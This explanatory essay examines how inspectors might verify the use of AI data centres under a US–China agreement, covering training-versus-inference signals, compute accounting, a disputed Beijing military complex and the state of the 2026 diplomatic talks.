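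Operating records are more informative because they can help distinguish training from inference. Training stores several extra numbers for each weight, so with common methods it needs about eight times as much memory per weight as inference. It also produces a series of saved copies of the model, each slightly different from the last. But the owner keeps these records and can forge them.

An analyst would need to know how often each pattern occurs under each use before assigning it a likelihood ratio. Part of this is predicting how efficiently a given job should run on a given cluster and how much power it should draw, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem.

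Even a perfect test for training would leave most of the problem unsolved if an agreement permits some training. In an invented example, 168 of 200 data centres do only inference, 30 do permitted training and two do prohibited training. A test that detects 95% of training sites and wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag about 39 sites, and each flagged site would have a 4.9% chance of doing prohibited training. A perfect test would raise this only to 6.3%, because it would still flag all 30 permitted sites.

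A prohibited run may differ from a permitted one only in its size. Suppose an agreement limits a run to 10²⁵ calculations. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at most, and large runs often achieve around 40% of the maximum. At that rate, 5,000 H100s would reach the limit in 58 days, but at 20% of the maximum they would take 116. An observer who knew only that 5,000 H100s had been training one model for 80 days would not know whether the owner had broken the agreement.

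### Training that looks like inference

Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to distinguish from inference. In this kind of training, a model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is inference. If 8,000 of a cluster's 10,000 chips generate attempts and 2,000 adjust the weights, an inspector who checks a random chip will probably find it doing inference.

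An owner could do the two jobs in different places, writing the attempts in a data centre it has declared as an inference site and then sending them to a smaller site that adjusts the weights. A trillion words of text fit on one large hard drive, so an inspector could not rely on seeing unusual network traffic. A company that sells an ordinary AI service also collects a great deal of text from its models, and it can train on that text later even if it did not originally plan to.

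An inspector with access could still check how often the model's weights change. A commercial service may use the same weights for weeks, whereas a reinforcement learning run has to keep replacing them. A trusted device could compute a short fingerprint of the weights at random times and report only whether it had changed. The owner would need to explain frequent changes. This would not catch an owner who generated the attempts with an unchanged model and did all the training elsewhere, although such training is usually less effective because the attempts soon become out of date.

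Daley also points out that a finished model can become more capable without new training if its owner gives it more computing time to reason about each question. A data centre used only for inference could then produce the abilities that a limit on training was meant to prevent. He still thinks it is sensible to monitor training compute for now, because a large training run needs many chips and a lot of power and leaves evidence before the model is finished. But he expects that negotiators will have to change what they monitor as the technology changes.

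### The military complex near Beijing

In early 2025 the Financial Times reported that China was building a military complex southwest of Beijing. Satellite images showed at least 100 cranes at work, and the site covers about 1,500 acres, ten times the area of the Pentagon, according to a summary in Asia Times. Construction began in mid-2024. Guards turned away reporters who tried to approach. Military experts told the Financial Times that they expected the site to include fortified bunkers for China's leaders.

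In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Joe Webster says he thinks the complex could also hide a data centre for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Webster is a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council but was giving his personal opinion. He argues that the site is large enough, that its military purpose would explain the guards, and that a nearby lake could cool the chips and partly hide their heat. He also points out that training works best on one large campus. He acknowledges that he found no public evidence of large AI computing facilities there in what he calls a "preliminary, non-specialist review", and accepts that the complex is probably a command centre as well.

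Webster's arguments show that a data centre could fit on the site, but not that the site looks more like a data centre than a command centre. A command centre is at least as likely to have guards, underground works and a large area. He compares the complex with Meta's planned campus in Louisiana, which he puts at about 92 acres, but that appears to be the floor area of the buildings. Meta's land covers more than 2,000 acres, so the Beijing site is not unusually spacious for a very large data centre.

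The army also has an ordinary reason to build. Military experts cited in Grey Dynamics' *China's Military Ambition Seen in World's Largest Command Center* expect the new complex to replace the army's current command centre in the Western Hills, which state television described in 2017 as 100 metres underground. Hsu Yen-chi, a researcher at a think tank in Taipei, told reporters that the site looked less like a bunker than like an administrative centre or a large training base, and neither of those would need a large AI data centre.

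Webster is right that a government committed to a covert programme would conceal the evidence, but finding nothing should still lower the probability of a hidden data centre. The reduction should be small after a quick review like his and much larger after a careful study of power lines and cooling.

A specialist could do that study. A data centre the size of the one in Memphis needs about 300 MW, probably far more than a headquarters does, so new transmission lines with that much capacity would be a good reason to take Webster's suggestion seriously. Lakes around Beijing normally freeze in winter, so a patch that stayed unfrozen could also be a sign of warm water from a data centre's cooling system.

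A modern headquarters will almost certainly contain computers, and probably some AI chips for analysing images or planning operations. Finding chips there would therefore support the claim that China's army uses AI, but would be only weak evidence that the complex hides one of the world's largest training sites. On the public evidence, the complex is much more likely to be a command or administrative centre. Western intelligence agencies already watch it closely, so it would be an odd place to hide anything else.

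### Eighty-eight organisations with military ties

*China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) is a larger study of data centres whose existence nobody disputes. The intelligence company Strider and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American non-profit that promotes US competitiveness in AI, identified 207 AI data centres that Chinese organisations own, of which 106 were operating and 101 had been announced. They found 318 owners, operators and technology suppliers, then added the companies' direct parents to reach 856 organisations. At least 88 of the 856, or 10.3%, had ties to the Chinese army, the defence industry or organisations under US restrictions.

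Whether 88 is a lot depends on how many organisations of this kind would have such ties anyway. The best available comparison is in the same study. Strider ran a similar check on more than 2,000 companies that had registered AI services with China's internet regulator, a group that includes makers of photo editors and virtual avatars. It flagged 208 of them. Because the study doesn't give the exact total, the percentages for that group are upper limits:

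| Tie | Data-centre organisations | Registered AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Army | 59 (6.9%) | 135 (up to 6.8%) |
| Defence industry | 53 (6.2%) | 141 (up to 7.1%) |
| Organisations under US restrictions | 29 (3.4%) | 23 (up to 1.2%) |
| At least one of these | 88 (10.3%) | 208 (up to 10.4%) |

Organisations involved in data centres were thus about as likely to have military ties as companies offering AI services to the public. They were about three times as likely as those companies to have ties to restricted organisations, perhaps because US restrictions focus on makers of chips and computers. But both groups work in AI, so the comparison doesn't show how common such ties are in the rest of the Chinese economy. To find that out, Strider would have to run the same check on businesses such as hotel chains and food companies of similar size.

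The 856 organisations also include many that may have little to do with running a data centre. The study counts 602 parent companies and 318 direct participants, which add up to more than 856, so some organisations must be both. The flagged share of direct participants would be 28% if all 88 flagged organisations were in that group and well below 10% if most were parents, but the study doesn't give the split.

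It also doesn't give the number of data centres with at least one flagged participant, which could be high even if nothing unusual were going on. If each data centre involved five organisations, and each organisation had an independent 10% chance of a tie, about 41% of data centres would have at least one organisation with a tie. Independence is a simplification, because companies such as Huawei take part in several data centres.

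A tie can also mean many things. A company counts as tied if it is a registered supplier to the army, and the study doesn't list what each supplier sold. Some ties are more specific. Since 2017, 25 of the 318 participants had published AI research with institutes affiliated with the army. But 28 had published with organisations in the United States, Japan or four other allied countries over the same period, and 18 had done both.

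The Chengdu Intelligent Computing Center advertises "smart military" services, including drone development and the analysis of images for combat. This is much better evidence of military work than the count is. The advertisement doesn't prove that the army is a customer, but very few purely commercial data centres would offer such services publicly. It is poor evidence of a covert programme, though, because a covert programme would be unlikely to advertise.

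Strider sells intelligence about ties of this kind, and its study *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* advises companies to monitor Chinese activity in close to real time. On the study's promotional page, Strider says that "many" of the 856 organisations have such ties, without giving the figure of 88. Its commercial interest doesn't make the count wrong, but outsiders can't easily check how it decided each case, because the study relies partly on Strider's private data and readers have to write to the company to see the sources.

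### What heavy security shows

A company with a valuable model has good reason to want guards and isolated networks at its data centre, even though both look suspicious. Someone who copies the model's weights gets the result of a very expensive training run and can remove any safeguards. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), from the American research organisation RAND, sets out a design for sites that could protect models from the most capable foreign governments. The design divides the computers into compartments connected by data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction. It also restricts physical access, limits connections to the outside and fixes the software in advance.

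RAND recommends such sites for national security and emergency services, and believes they can be built now with proven technology. They are inference sites, so if governments adopt the design, some of the world's most heavily guarded AI data centres will do no training.

Heavy security is therefore like a gas mask in that its absence is stronger evidence than its presence, though this comparison is the author's, not RAND's. Honest and dishonest owners both have something to protect, but a government would be unlikely to leave a secret AI project open to thieves. If 95% of covert projects and 70% of honest owners with valuable models had strong security, finding it would multiply the odds of a covert project by only 1.4, while finding a site without it would divide them by six.

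Security also removes some signals that analysts might otherwise use. A public AI service exchanges data with customers all day, but a secure inference site has few outside connections, so its traffic looks like a training site's. Because light traffic and armed guards both result from tight security, an analyst who treated them as separate signs of secret training would be counting the same evidence twice.

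Some kinds of secrecy are harder to explain as protection against theft. An owner can protect its model weights from thieves without denying that the data centre exists or inventing a tenant. It could probably also accept a sealed electricity meter outside the building without putting the weights at risk, so refusing one would be better evidence of a prohibited run than heavy guarding would be.

### Checking what the owner declares

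Most verification proposals avoid guessing from outside. The owner says what the chips are doing, and inspectors test that claim. Applied to one data centre, the scheme that Baker and colleagues describe works roughly like this:

1. The owner declares its large computing jobs, including the models, data and code, preferably through technology that keeps the details confidential.
2. Inspectors check that the jobs produced the models and outputs the owner says they did.
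3. They check that the models, data and code follow the rules, for example by testing whether a model would help someone make a weapon of mass destruction.
4. They add up the computing that the declared jobs required and compare it with the amount the site carried out. This is called compute accounting.

For the second step, inspectors can repeat part of the work. During training, the owner saves copies of the model at intervals. Inspectors can rerun the training from one saved copy to the next on computers they trust. If the result matches the later copy, that part of the run probably happened as described. If 1% of a site's entries were false and a repeat always exposed a false entry, checking 300 at random would give a 95% chance of catching at least one.

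Honest repeats don't always match exactly, because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order. Inspectors have to allow small differences, which a cheat might exploit. Faulty equipment will also cause some mismatches. If inspectors repeated 10,000 calculations a day and 0.1% of honest ones failed to match, they would have ten false alarms a day. The parties would need to agree beforehand on how to investigate them.

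Repeating declared jobs can't reveal a job the owner left out, so the scheme also needs compute accounting. Suppose a site draws 100 MW and uses 72,000 MWh in a 30-day month, while its declared jobs should have used 68,400 MWh. The unexplained 5% would be enough to run about 4,000 H100s all month, which could be the kind of project the scheme is meant to catch. But if predictions of energy use are commonly wrong by 5%, the gap could easily be a prediction error.

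Three of the six layers in their scheme depend on technology at the data centre:

| Technology | What it would record | Use with existing chips | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Traces of the code each chip ran | Insecure chips may need replacing | Proof that the traces describe the real job; hardware that both sides trust |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Possible, but the strongest versions need new hardware | A way to show that a cluster ran only the declared job |
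| Power meters and similar sensors | Physical signs of how hard the chips worked | Possible | Good predictions of power use; tests for data and code designed to fool a repeat |

The taps and sensors could work without trustworthy AI chips, but both sides would have to trust the taps and sensors themselves. An owner would worry that a foreign tap was copying its model, and an inspector would worry that the owner had tampered with the tap. Inspectors would still have to visit to count chips and look for cables that bypass the taps. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could make refusal to cooperate itself a violation, much as nuclear safeguards do.

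Much of this remains untested. The study is a working paper that had not been through formal peer review, and it draws on published research and 18 expert interviews. It outlines a plausible answer to every practical problem it identifies, but many of the technologies don't exist yet or have never been tested against a determined attacker. It predicts that states could get round the technical layers until there is substantial progress. Its conclusion that states could eventually verify compliance is better read as a research plan than as a description of what inspectors could do at a data centre today.

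### When better monitoring reveals more secrets

Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would each declare very large training runs in advance. Each would get some warning of what the other was doing, and neither would have to stop training. A jointly run technical body would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and ask for access when the two didn't match.

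Even summary records could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its chips are. An analyst could learn more by combining the records with satellite images and job advertisements. The other side could also keep the records and analyse them years later with better AI, so the owner has to consider what they might reveal then as well as now.

This is the trade-off Coe and Vaynman identified in arms control, but Daley thinks AI makes it worse through a feedback loop. A government that fears spying restricts what it shares. The other government then has more doubts about compliance, and domestic opponents of the agreement use those doubts to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better analysis doesn't necessarily help, because it gets more secrets out of the same records.

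Whether the loop prevents an agreement depends on the relative size of these effects. Suppose an inspector needs 50 records a month to be confident, and the owner would tolerate sharing 60. Better analysis might reduce the inspector's requirement to 30 but also make each record more revealing. An agreement would still be possible if the owner would then share 40 records, but not if the owner would share only 20. The danger Daley identifies is real, but nobody has measured either effect for AI data centres, so its likelihood is unknown.

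Daley proposes three remedies. The most important, which he calls filterability, is that monitoring equipment should separate proof of compliance from everything else and let the owner check what it collected and passed on. For example, an owner might give inspectors only digital fingerprints of its records and open a few randomly chosen records inside a sealed computer on the site. He cites research that reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but regards it as conjecture that the approach would work against a hostile government.

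He also wants independent teams to test claims about how a state might cheat. The teams would start from assumptions that both sides had already accepted, and would publish how uncertain their findings were but not instructions for cheating. This would make it harder for opponents to block an agreement by treating every imaginable trick as practical.

The last remedy is for countries to test monitoring methods together before they negotiate. An international group of scientists did this for nuclear tests, and its work later became part of the verification system for the 1996 test ban treaty. That took two decades, and Daley thinks AI needs much shorter rounds of testing, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises. He adds that detection has to come during a training run, because discovering a model after someone has finished and copied it gives no warning.

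### Where US–China talks stand

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI, but nothing they have announced would let either government check what the other's data centres are used for. After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first meeting that month, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN.

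In November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share their methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Shared testing methods could help with the joint exercises Daley wants, though they would concern how models behave and not how inspectors could find out where the models were trained.

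Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that the next day Trump announced they would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, without saying what these would be or when negotiations would start. Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that AI makes, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), reports that Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control. A promise about military decisions would be especially hard to verify, because a weapon that waits for a person's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't.

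On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent defended the restrictions after returning from Shenzhen.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, experts expected the talks to produce a way to report incidents, not a broad agreement on governing AI. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first have to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the current relationship might not allow much more than the September results. The two governments scheduled the next round for 27 November.
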